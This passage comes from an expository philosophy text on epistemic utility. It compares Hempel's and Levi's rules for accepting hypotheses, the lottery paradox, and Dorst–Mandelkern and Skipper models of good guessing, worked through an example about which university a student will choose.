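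He called the rule "far too liberal" for pure science. It would require a physicist to accept a sweeping new theory as soon as its probability reached 0.51. The rule also rejects informative claims whose probability is below one half. The friend's credence in "Yale" is 0.38, so the rule requires her to accept that Latif will not go to Yale, even though it is the school he is most likely to choose.

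### The four schools under Hempel's measure

Content still matters when someone has to choose one answer from several. The simple rule came from comparing a claim only with its negation and with suspending judgment. If we calculate the expected value of every possible answer, we also have to compare claims with different contents against each other.

Suppose first that the friend may only name a single school or suspend judgment. Each school has a cont of 0.75 and a probability below one half, so the expected values are all negative:

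- Yale: 0.75 × (0.76 − 1) = −0.18
- Harvard: 0.75 × (0.60 − 1) = −0.30
- Stanford: 0.75 × (0.40 − 1) = −0.45
- NYU: 0.75 × (0.24 − 1) = −0.57

Suspending judgment is worth 0, so she should say "somewhere". When no complete answer to a question has a probability above one half, a person restricted to these options can never do better than suspend judgment.

The outcome changes if she may also use disjunctions. Here are the four natural answers again:

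| Answer | cont | P | cont × (2P − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Yale, Harvard or Stanford" scores highest of all the answers, narrowly ahead of "Yale or Harvard". Adding Stanford halves the content but more than doubles 2P − 1, from 0.36 to 0.76. If 18% of earlier applicants had gone to Stanford and 14% to NYU, the two answers would tie at 0.18. If fewer had gone to Stanford and more to NYU, "Yale or Harvard" would score higher.

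This measure is better than the formulas that used P for both content and probability. It favours answers that name the most popular schools, and it rewards the friend for ruling something out. It also gives a contradiction the lowest possible value, −1. But the answer it rates highest is cautious, excluding only the least popular school. A friend who cares more about information cannot adjust the measure to favour "Yale or Harvard", let alone "Yale".

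### The lottery paradox

Applying the one-half rule to many claims leads to a more serious difficulty, the lottery paradox, which is usually credited to Henry Kyburg. Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and that exactly one will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so the rule requires us to accept that it will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. By closure, we must then accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But we also accept that one will win, so we have accepted a contradiction.

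Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.9999, a lottery with a million tickets would produce the same contradiction. Only a threshold of 1 avoids the contradiction in every lottery, but a person who accepts nothing short of certainty is again limited to uninformative answers like "somewhere".

At a threshold of one half, four schools are enough to produce the paradox. The friend's credence that Latif will not go to Yale is 0.62. Her credence that he will not go to Harvard is 0.70, to Stanford 0.80, and to NYU 0.88. Each is above one half, so she must accept all four claims, which together entail that he will go nowhere.

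Hempel's measure gives two very different values to what she has accepted, depending on whether we score the denials separately or as one claim. Each denial has a cont of 0.25. Wherever Latif goes, three of the denials are true and one is false, so separately they score 3 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50, compared with an expected 0.19 for the best single answer. Their conjunction is a contradiction, so it scores −1. The first calculation subtracts only the content of the false denial, while the second subtracts the content of the whole conjunction. Under closure, she must accept the conjunction along with its parts, so the second calculation describes her position.

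The friend might try to avoid the contradiction by following the third condition strictly. After accepting a denial, she would add it to K and recalculate her probabilities before considering the next. Suppose she begins with "not NYU" and then accepts "not Stanford". Only Yale and Harvard remain, and the probability of Yale is now 0.38/0.68, or about 0.56, so she accepts "Yale". But if she begins with "not Yale", the probability of "not Harvard" becomes 0.32/0.62, or about 0.52, so she accepts that too. Stanford then has a probability of 0.20/0.32 = 0.625, so she accepts "Stanford". This avoids the contradiction, but her conclusion depends on the order in which she considers the schools.

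Hempel described a case with the same structure in the next section of the 1962 article, while making a different point about statistical explanation. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails. Each sequence has a probability above 0.999 of not occurring, but the probability that none of them will occur is 0. He traced this to the multiplication rule for probabilities, by which a conjunction is generally less probable than either of its parts. He did not take this into account when he defended closure. Although a conjunction of true claims is always true, a conjunction of highly probable claims can be improbable, because the small risks of error add up.

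A variant in Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) shows that the accumulated risk matters even when the accepted claims are consistent. Suppose that the coin has produced one of 1,024 equally probable sequences, so that the other 1,023 did not occur. Before the tosses, each of those 1,023 denials had a probability of 1023/1024 and a cont of 1/1024. Their conjunction is equivalent to naming the sequence that did occur, so it had a probability of 1/1024 and a cont of 1023/1024. A person who accepted all these safe and nearly empty denials in advance would have committed herself to a complete answer that was almost certain to be false.

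### What Hempel thought was missing

In 1981, Hempel called the one-half rule "intuitively unreasonable" and said it leads to the lottery paradox, which also defeats the simpler proposal to accept whatever is probable enough. He still believed in epistemic utility and blamed the failure on his narrow view of the aims of science. Besides truth and content, scientists want their whole system of accepted hypotheses to be simple and to have explanatory and predictive power. He had already suggested in 1962 that a better measure might include simplicity and the extent to which theories organize other accepted statements.

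By 1981 Hempel doubted that anyone could make such a measure precise, partly under the influence of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Scientists value theories that apply to many kinds of phenomena, for instance, but it is unclear how to count the kinds. Newton's theory covers falling bodies, pendulums and planets. We could count these as three kinds, or as one because they obey the same laws, or as many more by separating falling metal from falling wood. Even if each value had an exact measure, scientists would disagree about how much weight to give it.

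Simplicity and explanatory power may help to explain why a physicist should not accept a sweeping theory with a probability of 0.51, but they don't resolve the lottery paradox. "Ticket 1 will lose" is as simple as "Ticket 2 will lose" and explains as little, so any rule that judges each claim separately and treats like cases alike must accept all 1,000 denials or none. To avoid the paradox without giving up closure or refusing to accept any of the denials on their own merits, we have to compare whole answers to a question and accept just one, along with its consequences, as Levi did.

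## How does Levi's rule decide how much to claim?

Isaac Levi joined the dispute about acceptance a few years after Rudner and Jeffrey. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) opposed the view that accepting a hypothesis just means acting on it in pursuit of some practical objective. Several authors had used modern statistics to argue for that view. Levi interpreted two standard statistical procedures differently and tentatively concluded that scientists can use them and still accept hypotheses in the sense of believing them.

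According to Olsson's *Levi and the Lottery* (2006), Levi first proposed in the same paper that inquirers may differ in how cautious they are. Otherwise, his early theory resembled Hempel's. *Potential Answers* (Olsson, 2006) explains that the two independently devised a theory in which an inquirer either accepts a complete answer or suspends judgment altogether.

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi expanded the inquirer's options to include disjunctions of complete answers. He kept the resulting rule in his later books, with changes of detail, and restated it in a few pages in *Degrees of Belief* (Levi 2005).

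### Partial suspension of judgment

Levi's inquirer starts with a set of full beliefs that she treats as settled, much like Hempel's K. Her question divides what she still considers possible into cells. She can then add one cell, a disjunction of cells, or nothing to her beliefs.

Levi defended the disjunctions with the example of a three-candidate election. If an inquirer may accept that X, Y or Z in particular will win, he thought she should also be free to suspend judgment between any two of them, or among all three. He complained that philosophers tend to treat suspension as all or nothing. Someone who prefers definite conclusions should have to show that they serve the goals of inquiry better than partial suspension does, which she can't do if she excludes partial suspension from the start.

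Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, connects this view with the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce's maxim that nobody should block the path of inquiry. Two people with rival theories may want to investigate together without assuming that either is right. They can do so by suspending judgment between the theories and assuming only what the two have in common. Levi thought that people should always be able to do this, but he did not think it was always wise.

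Disjunctions also matter when two complete answers are equally attractive. Some philosophers recommend inferring the best explanation of the evidence. If two explanations tie for best, it seems natural to suspend judgment between them. Levi objects that a scale ranking only complete answers gives no reason to prefer this to choosing one of them. He therefore needs a measure of value that covers disjunctions too.

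### From a weighted average to P − qM

Levi assumes that an inquirer wants to avoid error and to gain valuable information. Let T be 1 if an answer A is true and 0 if it is false, and let α be the weight she puts on truth. Accepting A then has the value

αT + (1 − α)cont(A).

Levi uses a weighted average because he thinks a compromise between two aims should preserve any ranking of options they share, so an option that is better for both aims should also be better on the combined scale. He also requires the combined scale, like the two separate ones, to be a utility whose expected value we can calculate.

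The expected value of T is P(A), and cont(A) is 1 − M(A). The rest takes three steps:

1. The expected value of accepting A is αP(A) + (1 − α)(1 − M(A)).
2. Dividing by α, and writing q for (1 − α)/α, gives P(A) + q − qM(A).
3. Subtracting q, which is the same for every answer, leaves P(A) − qM(A).

Dividing by a positive number and subtracting a constant do not change the ranking, so the inquirer can choose the answer with the highest P(A) − qM(A). Levi calls q her degree of boldness, a name he took from Jeffrey. In 1967 he had called it the "degree of caution", although an inquirer becomes less cautious as q rises. If she puts five sevenths of the weight on truth, q is 0.4, and if she weights truth and content equally, q is 1.

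M can differ between cells. Levi lets it reflect whatever the inquirer values in an answer, such as simplicity or explanatory power. Suppose a question has three cells, one of which would explain much more than the others. An inquirer might give that cell an M of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each. That cell then has a cont of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. Its higher cont does not make it more probable. Levi rejects the idea that simplicity is a sign of truth, and he compares adopting it as a general principle to "fatuous optimism".

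### Deciding cell by cell

Latif's friend does not need to score all fifteen answers. Both P and M add up across cells, so the score of a disjunction is the sum of P − qM for each of its cells. She gets the highest total by keeping every cell that contributes a positive amount and dropping every cell that contributes a negative amount. Levi's rule therefore has an equivalent form:

- Reject a cell if its credence is below q times its M.
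- Accept the disjunction of the cells that remain.

With n equal cells, M is 1/n for each, so she drops every cell whose credence is below q/n. If a cell's credence is exactly q/n, keeping it and dropping it give the same score, and Levi recommends keeping it, which gives the weaker of the tied answers.

This shortcut depends on using cont to measure content. Levi assumes that ruling out a cell is worth the same however many others the inquirer has already ruled out. If she measured content in bits instead, ruling out later cells would be worth more than ruling out earlier ones, and she could not decide whether to rule out Stanford without knowing which others she would rule out.

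### Why boldness has an upper limit

Levi requires that no error be more valuable than a truth. The least valuable truth is "somewhere", which has no content and is worth α. No error is worth more than a contradiction, which has a content of 1 and is worth 1 − α. So α must be at least 1 − α, which means that α is at least one half and q is at most 1.

Olsson gives another argument for the same limit on q. Suspending judgment has P = 1 and M = 1, so it scores 1 − q, while a contradiction has P = 0 and M = 0, so it scores 0. If q is above 1, suspending judgment scores below 0, and the inquirer would rather contradict herself than suspend judgment.

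Under the limit, she never has to reject every cell, so what she accepts is consistent. Her credences and the M values each add up to 1, so at least one cell must have a credence no lower than its M, and she doesn't have to reject that cell.

Latif's friend also accepts everything that follows from what she accepts, because she adds a single disjunction with all its consequences. Accepting every sufficiently probable claim would not guarantee this. If she accepted every claim with a probability above 0.75, she would accept that Latif will not go to Stanford (0.80) and that he will not go to NYU (0.88). But she would not accept "Yale or Harvard", which follows from the two together, because its probability is 0.68.

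### The four schools at three levels of boldness

With equal cells, each school's contribution is its credence minus q/4:

| School | Credence | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Harvard | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Stanford | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| NYU | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 |

At q = 0.4 every contribution is positive, so the friend keeps all four schools and suspends judgment. At q = 0.6 she drops NYU and accepts "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", which scores 0.43, compared with 0.40 for "somewhere" and 0.38 for "Yale or Harvard". At q = 1 she also drops Stanford and accepts "Yale or Harvard", which scores 0.18. Her answer changes at q = 0.48, when the threshold passes her credence in NYU, and again at q = 0.8, when it passes her credence in Stanford.

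Levi's rule never selects "Yale" alone. To drop Harvard, she would need a threshold above 0.30, and so a q above 1.2. At q = 1.3, "Yale" would score highest, but a contradiction would also score higher than "somewhere". Levi's limit on boldness therefore excludes the guess that many people would find most natural.

The limit excludes "Yale" because Harvard is too probable, not because "Yale" is probably false. Suppose the probabilities were 38% for Yale, 24% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 18% for NYU. At q = 1, every school except Yale would fall below the threshold of 0.25, and the friend would accept "Yale" with a credence of only 0.38. The rule compares each cell's probability with q times its M, so it can accept an answer with a probability below one half if every other answer falls below its threshold.

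This is surprising because, for Levi, accepting an answer is a much greater commitment than guessing. On his view, the inquirer commits herself to being certain of what she accepts and stops treating the rejected cells as real possibilities. Someone may reasonably guess "Yale" at a probability of 0.38, but it is much harder to see why she should become certain of it.

Levi also allows the inquirer to reapply the rule to the remaining cells, with updated figures, until she has nothing more to drop. After the friend accepts "Yale or Harvard" at q = 1, her credences become 0.56 in Yale and 0.44 in Harvard. With two equal cells the threshold is 0.5, so she drops Harvard too and is left with "Yale". The same happens for any q above about 0.88. But "Yale" scored only 0.13 in the original comparison, less than the 0.18 for "Yale or Harvard". Repeating the rule can therefore lead her to an answer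 that does not have the highest expected value by her original standard.

### Predicting the colour of a liquid

Olsson applies the rule to a chemical experiment. An inquirer wants to know whether a liquid will be red, white or blue after a reaction. The experiment is difficult or expensive, so she tries to predict the result. Her credences are 0.90 in red, 0.09 in white and 0.01 in blue, and she gives each colour an M of 1/3. The most probable answers of each size score as follows:

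| Answer | P | Score at q = 0.3 | Score at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Red or white | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Red, white or blue | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

At q = 0.3 the threshold is 0.1. White and blue both have probabilities below it, so she rejects them and accepts "red" without entering the laboratory. At q = 0.2 the threshold is about 0.067, so she rejects only blue and accepts "red or white". Olsson remarks that she may then be tempted to run the experiment after all.

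At the lower level of boldness, q = 0.2, the disjunctions Levi added to the options change what the inquirer accepts. If she could choose only between a single colour and suspension, she would accept "red", since its 0.83 is higher than suspension's 0.80. With "red or white" also available, she prefers it because it removes most of the risk of error while still ruling out blue. If she then applied the rule again, however, her credence in white would be 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, which is below the new threshold of 0.1, so she would accept "red" anyway.

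### One lottery and two questions

Levi's rule avoids the lottery paradox within a single question, but its results depend on which question the inquirer asks. If she asks which ticket will win the 1,000-ticket lottery, the question has 1,000 cells, each with a credence of 0.001. With equal cells, the threshold for rejection is q/1000, which is never above 0.001. No ticket's credence is below that threshold, so she rejects none at any permitted level of boldness and suspends judgment.

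Suppose she asks instead whether ticket 1 will win. This question has two cells, "ticket 1 will win" and "ticket 1 will lose", each with an M of 1/2. She rejects the first if its probability, 0.001, is below q/2, so whenever q is above 0.002 she accepts that ticket 1 will lose. Levi recognized in 1967 that the rule has both results.

Her credence that ticket 1 will win is 0.001 in both cases, but the value of excluding this possibility depends on the question. The claim that ticket 1 will lose has a cont of 0.001 as an answer to "Which ticket will win?", because it rules out one cell in a thousand. It has a cont of 0.5 as an answer to "Will ticket 1 win?", because it rules out one of two cells. The extra content makes the claim worth accepting in the second case, even though the risk of error is the same.

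The way someone divides a question can also change the answer, even when the topic stays the same. Suppose that Latif could start at Yale on either of two dates, and that the friend lists these as separate cells with a credence of 0.19 each. There are now five cells, so at q = 1 the threshold is 0.20. Both Yale cells fall below it, so the friend rules out the most popular school just because she described it in more detail. NYU also falls below the threshold. Stanford is exactly at 0.20, which is enough to avoid rejection, so she accepts "Harvard or Stanford".

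Levi can avoid this result because he doesn't require every cell to have the same M. If the friend doesn't care when Latif starts, she can divide Yale's original M of 0.25 between the two dates. Each then has an M of 0.125, neither is rejected, and her answer is still "Yale or Harvard". But the rule does not determine which distinctions she should care about. Levi discussed the bias that M can introduce into a different problem, the choice of initial credences, and replied that making the bias explicit lets us keep it under critical control.

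### Is it a problem that acceptance depends on the question?

Levi treats dependence on a question as part of what it means to accept something. On his view, inquiry begins with a question, and the inquirer chooses the answer that best serves her aims in asking it. Olsson defends Levi, doubting that anyone would care about acceptance where there is no issue to settle. He thinks critics have to show why we need a kind of acceptance that does not depend on a question.

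The rule needs a further restriction to prevent contradictions. Without one, someone could ask a separate question about every ticket, accept each time that the ticket will lose, and then combine the answers. The same problem can arise with Latif. At q = 1, the friend asks where he will go and answers "Yale or Harvard". She then asks whether he will go to Yale, for which the threshold is 0.5, and answers no. She also answers no when she asks about Harvard. Each is the best answer to its own question, but together they entail that he will go nowhere.

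On Olsson's account, Levi's approach therefore forbids an inquirer from accepting answers to different questions at the same time. She has to take the questions one by one and update her credences after each. Olsson shows that this prevents the contradiction in a lottery with a million tickets. To illustrate, he uses a simple rule on which an inquirer accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.99. Each time she excludes a ticket, the remaining tickets become more likely to win. When 99 are left, each has a probability of losing just below 0.99, so she has to stop.

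Olsson sees nothing that an inquirer would lose by proceeding in this way instead of combining the answers. But the inquirer's final position is hardly reasonable. She has become certain that the winner is among the last 99 tickets, although the probability of this was about 0.0001 when she began. If she had taken the tickets in a different order, she would be equally certain about a different 99. Levi's own rule has a similar result in the smaller lottery. At q = 0.5, an inquirer who asks about one ticket at a time excludes 996 of the 1,000 and becomes certain that one of the last four will win.

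The order of questions also matters with only four schools. At q = 1, if the friend first asks where Latif will go, she accepts "Yale or Harvard". Her credence in Yale rises to 0.56, so if she then asks whether he will go to Yale, she answers yes. If she instead starts by asking whether he will go to Yale, she answers no, and her credences in the other schools become 0.48 for Harvard, 0.32 for Stanford and 0.19 for NYU. When she then asks where he will go, the threshold is one third, so she rejects Stanford and NYU. With the same evidence and the same boldness, she ends up certain of Yale or certain of Harvard depending on which question she asks first.

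Levi's rule depends on how the friend groups the cells as well as on how she weights them, so its answers can differ between questions even if "Yale" has the same M in both. Suppose "Yale" keeps its M of 0.25. Then "not Yale" has an M of 0.75 and a credence of only 0.62. At q = 1 the friend would reject "not Yale" and accept "Yale" when she asks whether Latif will go to Yale, but she would still answer "Yale or Harvard" when she asks where he will go. Keeping M fixed does remove the difference in the lottery, since the rule doesn't reject a ticket with an M of 0.001 under either question.

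Olsson discusses another awkward consequence of Levi's view. Levi holds that knowledge is just true belief, so a person who correctly accepts that her lottery ticket will lose knows that it will. Most people would deny that she knows this. Olsson blames Levi's theory of knowledge rather than his rule for acceptance. He thinks that someone knows something only if her grounds would lead any reasonable person in her position to believe it, and many reasonable people with lottery tickets do not rule out winning.

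### Is a disjunction an answer?

Levi calls all the inquirer's options, including the disjunctions, potential answers to her question. Olsson objects that this misuses the term, because he understands a potential answer as a claim that would end the inquiry if the inquirer accepted it. Someone who wants to know the colour of a liquid will be satisfied to learn that it is red, but not that it is red or white. She would be even less satisfied with "red, white or blue", since she knew that before she asked.

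Olsson finds three possible replies in Levi's writings and thinks that all of them fail:

- A disjunction answers a more modest question, namely what is the strongest conclusion that the inquirer may draw from her present evidence. Olsson agrees that it does, but her original question was about the colour.
- A basic principle about how to set up an inquiry makes every disjunction a potential answer. Olsson replies that this only asserts what Levi needs to defend.
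- A disjunction is a partial answer, because it brings the inquirer closer to a complete one. This is true of "red or white", but "red, white or blue" brings her no closer.

He recommends that Levi keep the disjunctions as options but stop calling them answers. This would not change the rule, because accepting a disjunction just means rejecting the other cells, and nobody denies that the cells themselves are potential answers.

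The objection is still useful because it separates how much to accept now from when to stop investigating. Levi wrote in 1967 that an inquirer without a complete answer will keep looking for evidence if the search takes few resources. So if Latif's friend accepts "Yale or Harvard", she has good reason to ask him about it the next time they meet. The rule identifies the best position on her present evidence, but it does not determine whether that position is good enough for her to stop investigating.

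### What fixes the value of q?

The formal argument shows only that q must lie between 0 and 1. At q = 0, the inquirer gives content no weight and never goes beyond what she already believes. Two people with the same evidence and the same question can use different values of q above 0, and so accept different answers, without either being irrational. Olsson applies this to people who buy lottery tickets. They do not rule out winning, and he describes them as more cautious than people who rule it out.

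This leaves the choice to temperament, roughly as James did. Levi's rule does require the inquirer to be consistent once she has chosen. If she drops Stanford at q = 0.85, she must also drop NYU, which has a lower credence and the same M. But if the friend's critics say she should have been more cautious, the rule can't show whether they are right.

Levi offers a way to compare claims without first choosing a value of q. It starts with how bold an inquirer would have to be to reject each cell. The friend would reject NYU at any boldness above 0.48 and Stanford at any above 0.80, but she would never reject Yale or Harvard in a single application of the rule. Levi subtracts these thresholds from 1 to measure how surprising each outcome would be. NYU gets 0.52, Stanford gets 0.20, and the other two get 0. He then measures the degree of belief in a claim by how surprising its negation would be,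 so her degree of belief is 0.52 in "not NYU" and 0.20 in "not Stanford".

Spohn's *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture* explains that these degrees, unlike probabilities, satisfy principles that the economist George Shackle proposed in 1949. A conjunction has the same degree as its weakest part. "Yale or Harvard" is equivalent to "not NYU and not Stanford", so its degree is 0.20. Its probability is 0.68, lower than the probability of either part. On Shackle's scale, an inquirer can set any threshold above zero, accept every claim that reaches it, and still have consistent beliefs that include all their logical consequences.

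Levi thinks that both scales deserve to be called degrees of belief, but that probabilities are for calculating expected values and Shackle's degrees are for deciding what to add to one's beliefs. The friend still needs a q to make that decision, because choosing a threshold on the Shackle scale is the same as choosing a level of boldness.

### Giving up a belief

Levi thought that an inquirer could become certain of what she accepts and still change her mind later. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, quotes his view that "certainty does not imply incorrigibility". The friend who accepts "Yale or Harvard" no longer considers Stanford a real possibility, but she might then hear from a reliable source that Latif has enrolled there. She would have to give up either her conclusion or her trust in the source.

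Spohn explains that a person who only gives up beliefs runs no risk of acquiring a false one, so on Levi's account she should try to lose as little valuable information as possible. Levi found that minimizing the loss of cont gives poor results, so he replaced cont with a modified measure that is not additive across cells. Rott (2006) argues in *The value of truth and the value of information* that Levi's account of adding beliefs, which uses both truth and information, is more successful than his account of giving them up, which uses only information.

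## What makes one guess better than another?

Latif's friend can guess "Yale" without the commitment that acceptance involves for Levi, and the guess seems fine even at a credence of 0.38. Some other answers seem odd even though they are more probable. "Not Yale" has a probability of 0.62 and "Yale, Stanford or NYU" has 0.70, but hardly anyone who had seen the figures would give either answer when asked where Latif will go. Dorst and Mandelkern, and Holguín in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022), looked for the principles behind such judgments.

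### Five constraints on guessing

Several simple rules give the wrong results. A rule that people should guess only what they consider more likely than not excludes "Yale", and a rule that they should always name the most probable school excludes "Yale or Harvard", though both are good guesses. A rule that allows any sufficiently probable answer needs a threshold of 0.38 or lower to allow "Yale", but it then also allows "Yale or Stanford" (0.58), which is an odd guess because it leaves out Harvard.

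Dorst and Mandelkern propose five constraints instead, and they credit Holguín with the third and fourth:

- Improbable Guessing: a guess can be permissible even if its probability is below one half.
- Question Sensitivity: whether a guess is permissible depends on the question as well as on the guess's probability. "Not Yale" is an odd answer to "Where will Latif go?" but a natural one to "Will Latif go to Yale?"
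- Optionality: for any number of cells, from one to all of them, it is permissible to make some guess that leaves open exactly that many.
- Filtering: a guess that includes a cell must also include every cell that is more probable.
- Fit: a guess must be a cell or a disjunction of cells, with nothing added that cuts across them.

Filtering excludes eleven of the fifteen answers about Latif and leaves the four natural ones. It excludes "Not Yale", which amounts to "Harvard, Stanford or NYU", because that answer includes three schools but omits a more probable one. Fit excludes answers such as "Yale, and it is cold in London" and "Yale, or he has a birthmark on his left toe". Some additions sound fine, such as "Yale, and I'm sure he'll love it". Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that listeners then take the question to include whether he will like it there.

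The constraints concern what it is rational to guess, and the evidence for them consists of judgments about examples like these.

### Deriving a score for guesses

Dorst and Mandelkern explain the constraints by giving each guess one value if it is true and another if it is false. A rational guesser chooses the guess with the highest expected value. They assume that any true guess is better than any false one, and that apart from its truth, a guess's value depends only on the share of cells it rules out. With equal cells this share is cont, so "Yale" and "NYU" have the same value if true.

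These assumptions imply Filtering. "Yale or Stanford" includes Stanford but omits the more probable Harvard. If the friend replaces Stanford with Harvard, her guess still rules out two schools, so its values if true and if false stay the same. But its probability of being true rises from 0.58 to 0.68, and a true guess is worth more than a false one, so its expected value rises. A similar swap improves any guess that includes one cell but omits a more probable one.

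Fit follows for a similar reason. "Yale, and it is cold in London" rules out the same three schools as "Yale" but is less likely to be true. The answer about the birthmark rules out no school, since Latif could have the birthmark and go anywhere. So it is no more informative than "somewhere" but, unlike "somewhere", it could be false.

To get an exact score, Dorst and Mandelkern set the value of every false guess at 0. If Latif goes to Stanford, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" have both excluded the right answer, and they see no reason to prefer one to the other. They set the value of a true but empty guess at 1. J, which must be at least 1, is the value of a maximally informative truth on this scale. The value of a true guess should then meet three conditions:

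1. If J is 1, every true guess is worth 1, because the guesser doesn't care about information.
2. If a guess has no content, it is worth 1 if true, whatever J is.
3. As content approaches 1, the value of a true guess approaches J.

J raised to the power of cont(A) meets all three. Because a false guess is worth nothing, the expected value of guessing A is

P(A) × J^cont(A).

Other formulas also meet the three conditions. For example, the value of a true guess could increase linearly with its content, as 1 + (J − 1) × cont(A). But "Yale" would then never be the best guess, however large J was. When J is very large, the scores are almost proportional to P × cont, which is 0.285 for "Yale" and 0.34 for "Yale or Harvard".

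The exponential formula can select "Yale" because each further school the friend rules out multiplies the value of a true guess by the same factor. With four schools, that factor is the fourth root of J. She should drop a school if the factor is larger than the ratio of the old probability to the new one:

| School to drop | Change in probability | Ratio | Worth dropping if J is above |
|---|---|---|---|
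| NYU | 1 to 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.67 |
| Stanford | 0.88 to 0.68 | 1.29 | 2.80 |
| Harvard | 0.68 to 0.38 | 1.79 | 10.25 |

The best guess therefore includes all four schools if J is below 1.67. It is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" between 1.67 and 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" above 10.25. When J is 10.25, a true "Yale" is worth about 5.7 times as much as a true "somewhere".

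The ratios rise down the table because each school the friend drops is more popular than the one before, and her guess has less probability left. The same is true of any question whose cells all have nonzero probability, so the thresholds always come in this order. For every number of cells, then, some value of J makes a guess of that size the best one, so the rule satisfies Optionality.

### How people choose J

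A person can use different values of J for different questions, or for the same question in different contexts. Dorst and Mandelkern do not think that practical stakes directly settle the value of J. A prize for guessing the exact number of jellybeans in a jar might lead someone to say "457", but that doesn't make 457 her best guess in the sense they mean.

Dorst and Mandelkern think that people favour values of J that make one guess stand out from its rivals. Suppose the probabilities were 40% each for Yale and Harvard and 10% each for Stanford and NYU. "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would be a bizarre guess, because "Yale, Harvard or NYU" has the same score at every value of J. "Yale or Harvard" can score up to 1.33 times as much as its closest rival. They use the name Clustering for the tendency to avoid guesses that separate cells with similar probabilities. They do not treat it as a strict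 rule, because "heads" is a permissible guess about a fair coin.

### Two complaints against Levi

Levi's rule selects the answer with the highest P − qM, so it also satisfies Filtering. Dorst and Mandelkern's first objection is that it violates Optionality when cells have equal probabilities, because it never permits the guess that a fair coin will land heads. "Heads" scores 0.5 − 0.5q, while "heads or tails" scores 1 − q, which is twice as much. When q is 1, both score 0, and following Levi's advice to keep tied cells means guessing "heads or tails". Without that advice, "heads" would be permissible at q = 1, but so would a contradiction, which also scores 0.

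The complaint about Levi's rule is correct, but the rule can also violate Optionality when there are no ties. The four schools have different probabilities, and Levi's limit on boldness still excludes "Yale". This is a stronger objection to the rule as an account of guessing than as an account of acceptance, because someone may guess that a fair coin will land heads but should not become certain of it.

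Their second complaint is that Levi's rule can rank a contradiction above a claim that might be true. On the question "Will Latif go to Yale?", the answer "yes" scores 0.38 − 0.5q. At q = 0.8 this is −0.02, while "He will go to Yale and he won't" scores 0. This happens because Levi gives false answers credit for their content, and a contradiction has the most content. Dorst and Mandelkern give no credit to false answers, so a contradiction scores 0 and any answer with a chance of being true scores more.

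The calculation is correct, but Levi's limit on boldness prevents his inquirer from ever accepting a contradiction. The ranking matters only to someone who uses the scores to compare answers other than the best one. Dorst and Mandelkern use their scores this way to explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific claim more probable than a broader claim it entails.

### Skipper's objections

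In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* (2023), Mattias Skipper agrees that good guesses balance probability against content, but objects to measuring content by the share of cells a guess rules out. One of his objections concerns cases where all the cells are equally probable. On the J rule, "heads" and "heads or tails" score the same when J is 4. With that value of J, the best guess about the roll of a fair die names four of the six numbers, which scores 1.06, compared with 0.53 for a single number and 1 for all six.

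Skipper finds this strange, since nothing about a fair die favours guesses with four numbers. He compares guessing to betting. A fair bookmaker might pay $6 for a correct bet on one number, $3 for a correct bet on two, and $1 for a bet on all six. Each bet has an expected payoff of $1, so someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk should be indifferent among them. He thinks some value of J should likewise make all guesses equally good whenever the cells are equally probable, and he calls this requirement Neutrality.

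His other objection concerns cells that neither guess includes. Suppose the golfer Woods has a 98% chance of winning a tournament, Mickelson has 1%, and "someone else" has 1%. On the J rule, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" if J is above 1.03. But listing the other players separately creates more cells, so ruling out Mickelson adds a smaller share of content. At J = 5, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once there are 159 players, although neither guess has changed in probability. Skipper holds that such a comparison should not depend on how many players share the last 1%.

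Dorst and Mandelkern could reply that the friend of a golf fan may use a higher J for a larger field. Their rule allows "Woods" in a field of any size, but with 1,000 players it requires a J above 25,000. It is hard to believe that naming a player with a 98% chance of winning requires valuing information so highly.

Skipper replaces the share of cells ruled out with the logarithm of n/c, where n is the number of cells in the question and c is the number that the guess leaves open. With equal cells, this is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf, calculated with natural logarithms. The expected value of a guess becomes

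P(A) × J^log(n/c), which equals P(A) × (n/c)^log J.

In the second form, changing n multiplies every guess's score by the same amount, so extra golfers cannot change the ranking. The formula also satisfies Neutrality. When J is e (about 2.72), log J is 1 and the score is P × n/c. For a fair die, the score is 1 whether the guess includes one number, four or all six.

For the four schools, Skipper's rule permits the same guesses as the original rule. The best guess includes all four schools when J is below 1.56, three up to 1.89, two up to 2.32, and only Yale above that. But Skipper's rule does not satisfy Optionality in every case. Suppose three horses, Ajax, Benji and Cody, have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%. When J reaches about 1.88, the best guess changes directly from all three horses to "Ajax". "Ajax or Benji" is never the best guess, although it is on the original rule when J is between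 2.28 and 3.51. But if the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, "Ajax or Benji" is the best guess on Skipper's rule when J is between 1.73 and 1.97.

Skipper does not regard this as a serious loss, because it seems odd to include Benji and omit Cody when their chances are so similar. Dorst and Mandelkern agree that such guesses are odd, but they say only that people tend to avoid them, whereas Skipper's rule forbids them below a precise threshold. If Ajax has a 50% chance, "Ajax or Benji" becomes permissible when Benji's chance reaches about 27.4%. Skipper concedes that this figure looks arbitrary, but replies that it follows from a formula he adopted for other reasons.

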